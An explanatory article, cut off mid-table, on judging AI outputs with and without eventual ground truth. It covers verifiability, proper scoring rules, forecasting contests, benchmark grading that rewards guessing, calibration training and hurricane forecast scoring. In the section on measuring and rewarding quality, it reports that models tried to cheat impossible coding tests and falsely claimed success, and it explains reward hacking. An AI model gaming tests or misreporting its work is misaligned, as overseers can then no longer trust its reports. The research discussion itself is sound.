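# Evaluating AI outputs with and without an eventual outcome to check them against

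## What does it mean for an AI output to be checkable, and when does the check arrive?

Evaluators can eventually check some AI outputs against a fact, such as whether it rained or whether a program crashed. For other outputs, no such fact ever turns up, so evaluators have to rely on opinion to judge quality. This distinction affects how companies train models and what buyers can sensibly pay for, and it is often less clear than it looks.

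Suppose someone sends a model two requests on a Monday. The first asks for the chance of rain in Leeds on Tuesday, and the model answers 70%. The second asks for a review of a research paper, and the model writes two pages recommending rejection because of weak statistics. By the following Monday, the person knows whether it rained. One wet Tuesday is poor evidence that 70% was right, but comparing several hundred forecasts with the actual weather gives good evidence of how accurate the model's forecasts are. The person still knows hardly any more about whether the review was right. The conference may have rejected the paper too, but that decision only reflects other reviewers' opinions.

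An *output* is whatever the model returns, whether a number or two pages of prose. The *evaluator* is the person or program that scores it. *Ground truth* is the fact or outcome the evaluator scores the output against, and it is *delayed* if it does not exist when the model answers but somebody observes it later. *Resolution* is both the moment a forecasting question receives its answer and the rule that determines that answer. For example, a question about rain in Leeds needs a rule that names a gauge and a minimum amount, or people may disagree about whether a light drizzle on one side of the city counts. A *reference answer* is written beforehand for comparison, like the answer key of a maths contest. It usually stands in for ground truth, but it can be wrong, and the evaluator may then mark a correct output as incorrect.

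### Four cases

An output is *verifiable* if the evaluator can check its quality against ground truth, now or later, at an acceptable cost. It is *non-verifiable* if the evaluator will never have ground truth about its quality. The definition includes both time and cost, which gives four cases.

| Case | When ground truth reaches the evaluator | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked at once | Within seconds or minutes | A proof in a formal language; code with a set of tests |
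| Checked later | After a wait, often until a known date | Tomorrow's rain; an election forecast |
| Checkable but too costly | Never in practice, though somebody could obtain it | Every factual statement in a long essay |
| Never checkable | Never | Whether a poem is beautiful; what would have happened if a client had ignored some advice |

Some checks on AI outputs are immediate. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of running tests on code, clicking a web address to see whether it exists, and passing a proof to Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Checking can be far easier than solving, as with a sudoku, and the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this "asymmetry of verification". But his *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) also gives examples where checking takes longer. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it,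 and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years, though anyone can propose it in a few seconds.

Outputs that are hard to check can become easy to check if someone writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, which Wei describes as front-loading the work. Sometimes this helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but someone still has to look up an obscure player.

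Checking an output can be dangerous as well as slow or expensive. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies advanced AI), discusses this problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The most direct test of an alignment method for superintelligent AI would be to build such a system and watch what it does, but if the method fails, the test itself may be a catastrophe. Safer tests exist, but they provide less information about whether the method would work on a superintelligent system.

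Outputs that can never be checked include more than matters of taste. If an adviser tells a firm not to open a Paris office and the firm agrees, the firm can observe its profits but never what it would have earned with the office. A study of many firms might estimate how well such advice works on average, but this particular piece of advice would still have no score.

Other writers use different categories. *LLM's Verification Problem* sorts tasks by whether verification is subjective, cheap or expensive, with no separate category for tasks whose check arrives later. *LLM verification* (2025) separates properties whose ground truth is human judgement from those whose ground truth lies in the world, and counts the former as easy to check. It disagrees with the table about how easy taste is to check because the two use different meanings of "good". If a good joke is one that people laugh at,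 laughter is ground truth and a small audience is enough to check it. But a survey of readers can't establish that a poem is good if a good poem is more than one that readers happen to like.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number-go-up" tasks by watching a metric. Normal science is harder to evaluate, though Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of doing so. For conceptual research, people can do little except think about the argument, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method.

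### Disagreement is a separate problem

A missing outcome is different from disagreement about what is good, though the two are easy to confuse. Two forecasters can disagree completely about an election, and the count will still show who won. People can also agree about something they have no way to test.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and *fuzzy* if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. They treat how well humans judge the output as a separate question. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can write down the exact rule, yet people do it very well. On the fuzzy tasks that they call hard to supervise, human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous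 aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905.

Paper reviews have no eventual outcome to check them against, and reviewers also disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts a quarter of all papers. Disagreement on a quarter of papers then means that each committee alone accepted an eighth, so each rejected half of the papers the other accepted.

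More reviewers per paper would make the average opinion steadier, but if most reviewers share a mistake, the average would still contain it.

### Measuring quality and rewarding it

Using a score to pay somebody or train a model is harder than using it only to judge how good an output is, because the score has to keep tracking quality when people or models are rewarded for raising it. Suppose that among reviews by human scientists, the longer ones tend to be more careful. Length is then a crude but usable measure. If a company starts rewarding a model for length, the model will produce long reviews whether or not they are careful, and the measure stops working. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure.

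Immediate checks have this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They expect a worse problem where the reward is human approval, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they miss. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it follows fairly directly from rewarding approval.

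*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) formalizes the difference between settings with and without ground truth. Let ω* be the true state of the world and aᵢ the answer that participant *i* gives. When ground truth is available, the reward can depend on both, as h(aᵢ, ω*). Proper scoring rules have this form, and under them a forecaster expects the best score from reporting the probability it believes. When answers are "subjective or too costly to be practical to verify", the reward can't depend on ω* and is instead hᵢ(I, a₁, …, aₙ), where I describes what the participants could know and how likely they think each state of the world is. An answer can then be compared only with other people's answers, which is the starting point of peer prediction. The definition also separates measuring from rewarding, with one function that turns the answers into a usable result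 and another that sets the rewards.

### Why AI progress may depend on checking

Researchers care about all this largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Without a usable score there is nothing to train on. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

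- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: an evaluator can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to one problem, where a bare pass or fail could not.

The two Monday requests fail different conditions. The rain forecast does badly on speed, because the outcome takes a day to arrive. A single outcome is also a noisy sign of whether 70% was right, though the noise averages out over enough forecasts. The review easily meets the speed and scale conditions, since a second model can grade thousands of reviews in an afternoon. But there is no agreement about what a good review is and no assurance that the grades track it, and faster grading does not help with either.

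Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has so far solved most of them. This is partly a selection effect, because researchers build benchmarks out of tasks they can score. Wei more or less acknowledges this in saying that benchmarks without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore shows that models improve quickly on checkable tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about other tasks. The word "proportional" is also too precise, because verifiability has no unit of measurement. Still, the law has held up well as a rule of thumb, and it led Wei to predict a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable wherever checking is easy.

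AISI reached a similar view through expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) put models at the level of human experts in some verifiable domains, such as mathematics and coding, with performance lagging elsewhere. Problem areas included aesthetic and intuitive judgements, as well as strategic decisions, which are difficult because their consequences take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to a particular action. AISI suggested that winning competitions no machine can grade, such as certain essay prizes, would be a sign of progress. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, describes systems as of September 2025, so it may be out of date.

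*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model usage per paper, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but the submissions' original authors gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one task with a different model and different software failed in much the same ways.

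This is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, at least for these two questions. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would require the same kind of test at two or more dates. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan worked on both the study and the November essay, and they acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in this debate. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and the team plans to repeat them with newer models.

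The agents had to send their drafts for AI review. The reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They had a fairly informative check during the work and failed to make good use of it, so better checking alone might not have saved these papers. This does not refute Wei's law, which concerns training.

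Forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to how quickly the ability to judge real-world usefulness improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research with a separate term for judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in real use. If that judgement improves by 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. At 3 standard deviations, the date is June 2027. Both rates are assumptions, and the choice between them moves the forecast by 20 months.

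### Hard to check, or hard to check yet?

The gap is arguably partly about timing. Nobody can grade a strategy memo properly on the day it arrives, but six months later some of its predictions have come true and others have not. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives similar examples. A company might judge a document on its culture by the effect on profit, and an idea for improving AI models eventually improves benchmark scores or doesn't. Waiting can change the verdict. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel but less feasible than researchers' own. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the projects based on human ideas. The later verdict was still an opinion, but the reviewers now had results to look at. Outcomes can also mislead,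 through luck or because the forecast itself changed what happened, and some conceptual research may be impossible to settle even after years.

Partial criteria can help before any outcome arrives. Suppose reproducing an experiment requires getting twelve separate things right. If one model gets three right and its successor gets ten, a pass/fail score records two failures, but a count of the requirements met shows the progress. The count also provides a training signal, provided that attempts are good enough for their scores to differ. When every attempt scores close to zero, a task can look unverifiable simply because the models are still bad at it.

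The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used separate criteria of this sort, and one of the rejected papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 for clarity. If the grading were repeated with newer models, the scores could show improvement well before any paper deserved acceptance. But they are only useful if papers that meet more of the criteria also tend to be better research. Both agents' papers had experiments, results and conclusions, yet neither had made much progress on its question.

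## How does a later outcome make it possible to reward an honest forecast?

If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow, that single day's weather can be enough to give them a reason to say so. The evaluator announces beforehand how the payment will depend on the report and the weather. The forecaster doesn't know yet whether it will rain, so they have to weigh what each report would earn in either case. With the right payments, they can expect to earn the most by reporting 70%.

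The most obvious way to pay a forecaster rewards exaggeration. Suppose they report a probability *q* of rain, and an evaluator pays them *q* pounds if it rains and 1 − *q* pounds if it doesn't, so that confident forecasts earn more when they are right. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, their average payment is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*. An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58 pounds on average, but a report of 1 earns 0.70. The average payment rises steadily with *q* for anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not, so they earn the most by claiming to be certain of it.

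### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability *q* and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 1 instead, the penalty is 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so their expected penalty rises to 0.30.

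To prove that honesty is best for every belief, take the expected penalty

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and differentiate it with respect to *q*. The derivative is −2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to 2(*q* − *p*). It is negative when the report is below the belief and positive when the report is above it, so the penalty is lowest at *q* = *p*.

The expected penalty also equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, so they can't avoid it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is tiny for small misreports. Saying 75% when you believe 70% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, so a forecaster who would be embarrassed by missing a storm may well exaggerate a little.

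*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property, in 1956. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. Paying a forecaster £1 whenever the outcome they called more likely happens is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes an outcome is 51% likely earns just as much by saying 99%.

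### The logarithmic score

The *logarithmic score*, which dates back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, is also strictly proper. The penalty is −ln *q* if it rains and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, so it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The derivative of the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which again changes from negative to positive at *q* = *p*.

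The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The table shows the penalties on a dry day and the average penalties for a forecaster who really believes the chance of rain is 70%.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier penalty if dry | Log penalty if dry | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
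| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast made with 99.9% confidence barely more than one made with 99%, while the logarithmic score adds another 2.3 points to the penalty. Under the logarithmic score, being wrong once with complete certainty permanently ruins a forecaster's average. Both rules are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

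One way to choose between the Brier score and the logarithmic score is to ask who will use the forecasts. Suppose each user takes a precaution, such as salting a road, if the forecast probability exceeds some threshold. The threshold is low when the precaution costs little compared with the damage it prevents. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that a proper score for yes/no events amounts to adding up the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1. The logarithmic score is therefore the more natural choice for forecasts used to guard against rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

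The choice of scoring rule can also change which forecaster scores better. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), where an event has a true probability of 70% and one forecaster reports 90% while another reports 51%. The 51% report has the better expected Brier score, but the 90% report has the better expected spherical score, which is also strictly proper. More data wouldn't settle this, because the two rules measure the size of an error differently. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing any forecasts.

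### The curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many proper scores, and those for a yes/no event can be built from convex curves, which bend upwards like a bowl. Suppose such a curve is drawn over the interval from 0 to 1, and the forecaster reports a probability *q*. The reward is set by the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. It is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects a reward equal to the line's height at *p*. The curve never dips below a line that touches it, so this expected reward can't exceed the curve's height at *p*, and reporting *p* achieves that height.

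For the Brier score, treated as a negative reward, the curve is −*p*(1 − *p*). At 0.7, the line that touches the curve there has a height of −0.21, and the line that touches it at 1 has a height of −0.30. These are the two average penalties from before. For the logarithmic score, the curve becomes vertical at both ends, so the penalty for a wrong claim of certainty has no limit.

Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score comes from a convex curve in this way. McCarthy, and Leonard Savage in 1971, found versions of this result for events with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general one. Because of this connection between curves and scores, an evaluator can design a new proper score by drawing a suitable curve, without having to prove again that honesty is optimal. The theory also covers continuous quantities such as temperature.

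### Calibration and information

An average Brier score mixes two different kinds of error. A forecaster may state probabilities that don't match how often the events happen, or may be unable to tell wet days from dry ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them for forecasts that take a limited number of values, such as 10%, 20% and so on:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

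*Reliability* is calculated by grouping the days by forecast, then averaging over all days the squared gap between the forecast and the share of days in its group on which it rained. Despite its name, reliability is better when it is lower, and zero means perfect calibration. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share of wet days and the overall share, so it is high when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. *Uncertainty* is the overall share of wet days multiplied by the overall share of dry days, and the forecaster cannot change it.

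Here are three invented forecasters over the same 40 days, 16 of which were wet.

| Forecaster | Forecasts and results | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10% on 20 days (2 wet), 90% on 20 days (14 wet) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Ben | 40% on all 40 days (16 wet) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cara | 10% on 20 days (2 wet), 70% on 20 days (14 wet) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

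Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are almost useless because they are the same every day. Ana is overconfident, but she knows much more than Ben and scores better. An evaluator with enough past data could make Ana's forecasts match Cara's by reading each 90% as 70%. No such correction would help Ben, because his forecasts contain no information about which days will be wet.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, applied the split to UK temperature forecasts from AI and physics-based models. As the forecasts looked further ahead, their resolution generally fell, meaning they became less informative, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities, or reliability, showed no clear trend.

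Small samples can make a good forecaster look miscalibrated. If someone forecasts a 50% chance of rain on ten days, and that is the true chance each day, it will still often rain on three or seven of them. On average, luck alone adds 0.025 to their reliability term, more than Ana's overconfidence added to hers.

### What an honest report doesn't guarantee

A proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting a belief honestly, but the reward may be too small to justify the work of forming an accurate belief. Suppose Ben could forecast as well as Cara if he studied weather charts for an hour a day. His average penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.15. If the evaluator deducts £1 per point, the hour saves him 9 pence on average, so he might as well keep giving his honest forecast of 40%.

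Multiplying the stakes by 100 keeps the score proper but makes it more expensive. The evaluator can also change the shape of the curve. Ben's study would move his belief from 40% to either 10% or 70%, and a curve that bends more sharply around 40% pays more for such a move. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, treats this as a separate design problem of finding the proper score that best motivates effort within a budget.

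Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable either. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who says 2% every morning gets an average Brier score of about 0.02, which is far better than Cara's 0.15 but takes no skill. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

Meteorologists often adjust for difficulty with a *skill score*, which measures how far a forecaster improves on a simple reference forecast such as the historical frequency. A perfect forecaster gets 1 and the reference gets 0. With Ben's constant 40% as the reference, Cara gets 1 − 0.15/0.24, or about 0.38. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single day is 10% and the forecaster believes 30%. The skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the reference's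 penalty, which is 0.81 if it rains and only 0.01 if it doesn't. An error on a dry day therefore counts 81 times as heavily, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5% instead of 30%. Murphy showed that the problem fades if the evaluator averages the penalties over many independent forecasts before dividing, but a skill score is a poor way to reward someone for a handful of forecasts.

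These results assume that the forecaster cares about the average score. Someone who wants to avoid large losses may report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. One remedy is to reward forecasters with lottery tickets, so that a better score gives them a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who would rather win than lose then wants the highest possible chance, however they feel about risk.

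### Contests with one prize

Most forecasters aren't paid according to their score. They compete for a prize or a place on a leaderboard, and Witkowski and colleagues show how this can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper score provides. Suppose two people forecast one event, and whoever has the better Brier score wins. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance, even though exaggerating worsens their expected score.

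Some real contestants think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. He told Kaggle in an interview that he modelled both who would win each game and what the other contestants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. An AI company that cares about first place on a forecasting leaderboard has the same incentive.

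Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly better than every alternative unless its rule for picking the winner includes some randomness. A rule without randomness can only divide the possible reports into finitely many groups, according to which outcomes make them win. There are infinitely many probabilities to report, so some different reports must do equally well.

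Their remedy is a lottery called ELF. With *n* contestants, each starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The evaluator scores everyone with a proper rule scaled to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and then adjusts each contestant's chance by 1/*n* times the difference between their score and the average score of the others. Contestants can't affect each other's scores, so each has the best chance of winning when they maximize their own expected score, which they do by forecasting honestly.

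In the two-person example, where the score is one minus the Brier penalty, the forecaster who believes the event is 80% likely and says so has a 48.5% chance of winning if it happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. Given that belief, their overall chance of winning is 50.5%. If they exaggerate to 95%, it falls to 49.4%.

The scheme's main weakness is that accuracy barely affects who wins. With 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster would have only a 2% chance of winning even if everyone else got everything completely wrong. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other scheme that rewards honesty picks the better forecaster more often without sometimes favouring the worse one.

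With many events, they suggest holding a separate lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, and honesty remains optimal if the events are independent and the contestants treat them that way. This seems impractical for most contests, though, because it can take a very large number of events. If one of two forecasters scores better by 0.02 per event on average, that forecaster wins each lottery with probability 0.51 and needs roughly 6,800 events to have a 95% chance of the prize.

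Having many questions doesn't always make an ordinary forecasting contest reward honesty, though many organizers have hoped it would. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2024) gives a counterexample in which one contestant knows the true probabilities and the others, who know nothing, report 50% on every question. Suppose one side of each question has a 90% chance, so the informed contestant would honestly report 90%. Their Brier penalty would be 0.01 for each question that goes as expected and 0.81 for each surprise, while the others get 0.25 on every question. The informed contestant would then lose if more than 30% of the questions were surprises. If they reported 70% instead, they would lose only if more than 40% were. Reporting 70% worsens their expected score but makes them less likely to lose the contest.

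Hedging gains the leader very little when there are many questions, since only about 10% of them should be surprises and an honest leader would nearly always win anyway. Still, hedging has no downside in a contest where only winning counts, and an evaluator who wanted the leader's true probabilities would get 70% instead of 90%. More encouragingly, Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and both are sufficiently unsure about the questions and about how good their opponent is.

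### When right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even when the correct answer is available, a scoring rule can reward guessing over honesty. Many AI benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models state falsehoods so confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts.

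DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. An ordinary benchmark would not have penalized those guesses.

The paper's proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's confidence in its answer is *c*, its expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, it is −0.6 points, so the model should say "I don't know".

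This is a proper score for a very coarse report, since the model reveals only whether its confidence is above the threshold. An evaluator can learn more by asking the same questions at several thresholds and checking how the rates of right and wrong answers change. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt such thresholds, because they doubt that separate hallucination tests would help much while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing. Their argument about incentives is sound, but it is based on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, and it doesn't measure how much models would improve if the grading changed.

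### Training a model to report its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a related change in training. Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers normally uses the same right-or-wrong reward. They had the model give a confidence *q* along with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

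A model does best under this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right, along with its true confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*² and so increases with *p*. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0% avoids any Brier penalty but earns 0, the lowest value *p*² can take.

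The logarithmic score would not work here. Suppose a model's best answer is 60% likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, giving that answer and reporting 60% confidence yields an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and report 0% confidence, which yields a reward of 0. The same is true whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold, but never to zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their result also holds for other proper scores as long as the penalty is bounded.

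They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

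| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

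On the task it trained on, the model became far better calibrated and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. A second model trained only to estimate confidence did nearly as well, although running two models takes more computation. On the other datasets, ordinary training made calibration worse, while training with the Brier penalty roughly halved the original calibration error. That still left a large average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy, so users couldn't rely on the model's stated confidence on new kinds of questions.

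Training on maths problems gave a similar result, with calibration error falling from 0.26 under the ordinary reward to 0.10. In another version, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 worked examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other kinds of question fell substantially. These experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by late-2026 standards, so they don't show how much the strongest models would gain.

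*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and aims to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, with one that uses the Brier score alone. Under the Brier score alone, a model that gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns as much as one that gives a right answer with 100% confidence. This reward can therefore teach a model to state its confidence accurately, but it gives the model no consistent reason to find the right answer.

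## Why can weather forecasts be scored so well, and what limits the score?

A proper score can only reward honesty if an outcome arrives, and few fields supply outcomes as reliably as weather forecasting. Forecasters learn within hours or days whether they were right, and they make the same kinds of forecast repeatedly. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and lead time, all from less than a year of global forecasts. That is far more than any election forecaster will ever have, although the pairs aren't independent, because one heatwave covers many neighbouring points on the map.

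Weather forecasts are also easy to score because thermometers, rain gauges and satellites record what happens regardless of what anyone predicted. Agencies fix definitions in advance, such as sustained winds of at least 74 mph for a hurricane, and archive each forecast when they issue it, so nobody can improve it afterwards. The forecast doesn't change the weather either. A hurricane warning may save lives by prompting people to evacuate, but the storm follows the same path, so a forecast of its path is much easier to score than a forecast of deaths.

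### How the National Hurricane Center scores a track

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the storm, analysts review the evidence and draw a *best track*, their final estimate of where the storm was and how strong it was (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). The position error is the distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position and the best-track position, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). NHC averages the errors separately for each lead time. In the 2025 Atlantic season, these averages ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours.

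Under fixed rules, a forecast counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the forecast's start time and at the time it predicted. If the National Hurricane Center issued a special advisory between the scheduled ones, the original forecast still counts, so forecasters can't replace a bad forecast with a better one.

Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so NHC also calculates a skill score, the percentage by which its error is lower than a baseline's. The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but not the current state of the atmosphere. At 48 hours in 2025, the official Atlantic track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline's averaged 190.6, which gives a skill of 72%. Adjusting for difficulty made more difference for forecasts of wind strength. NHC's average error at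 72 hours was 15.8 knots, 45% higher than its average over the previous five years. But many storms strengthened unusually fast that year, and the baseline's error rose even more, by 65%, so NHC's skill went up from 43% to 50%. Cangialosi and colleagues consider these baselines less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm than those of a whole season.

The best track differs slightly from the storm's actual path. Analysts smooth it by judgement and deliberately remove short wobbles, so it can lie 5 to 10 miles or more from the eye even when they know the eye's position very accurately. A forecaster who predicted the eye's position perfectly would still be scored as having some error. This matters when the average forecast error is 20 nautical miles, but hardly at all when it is 162.

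### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

NHC first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. The table compares the average track errors, in nautical miles, of its official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model. For each ocean, both columns cover the same forecasts.

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
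| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
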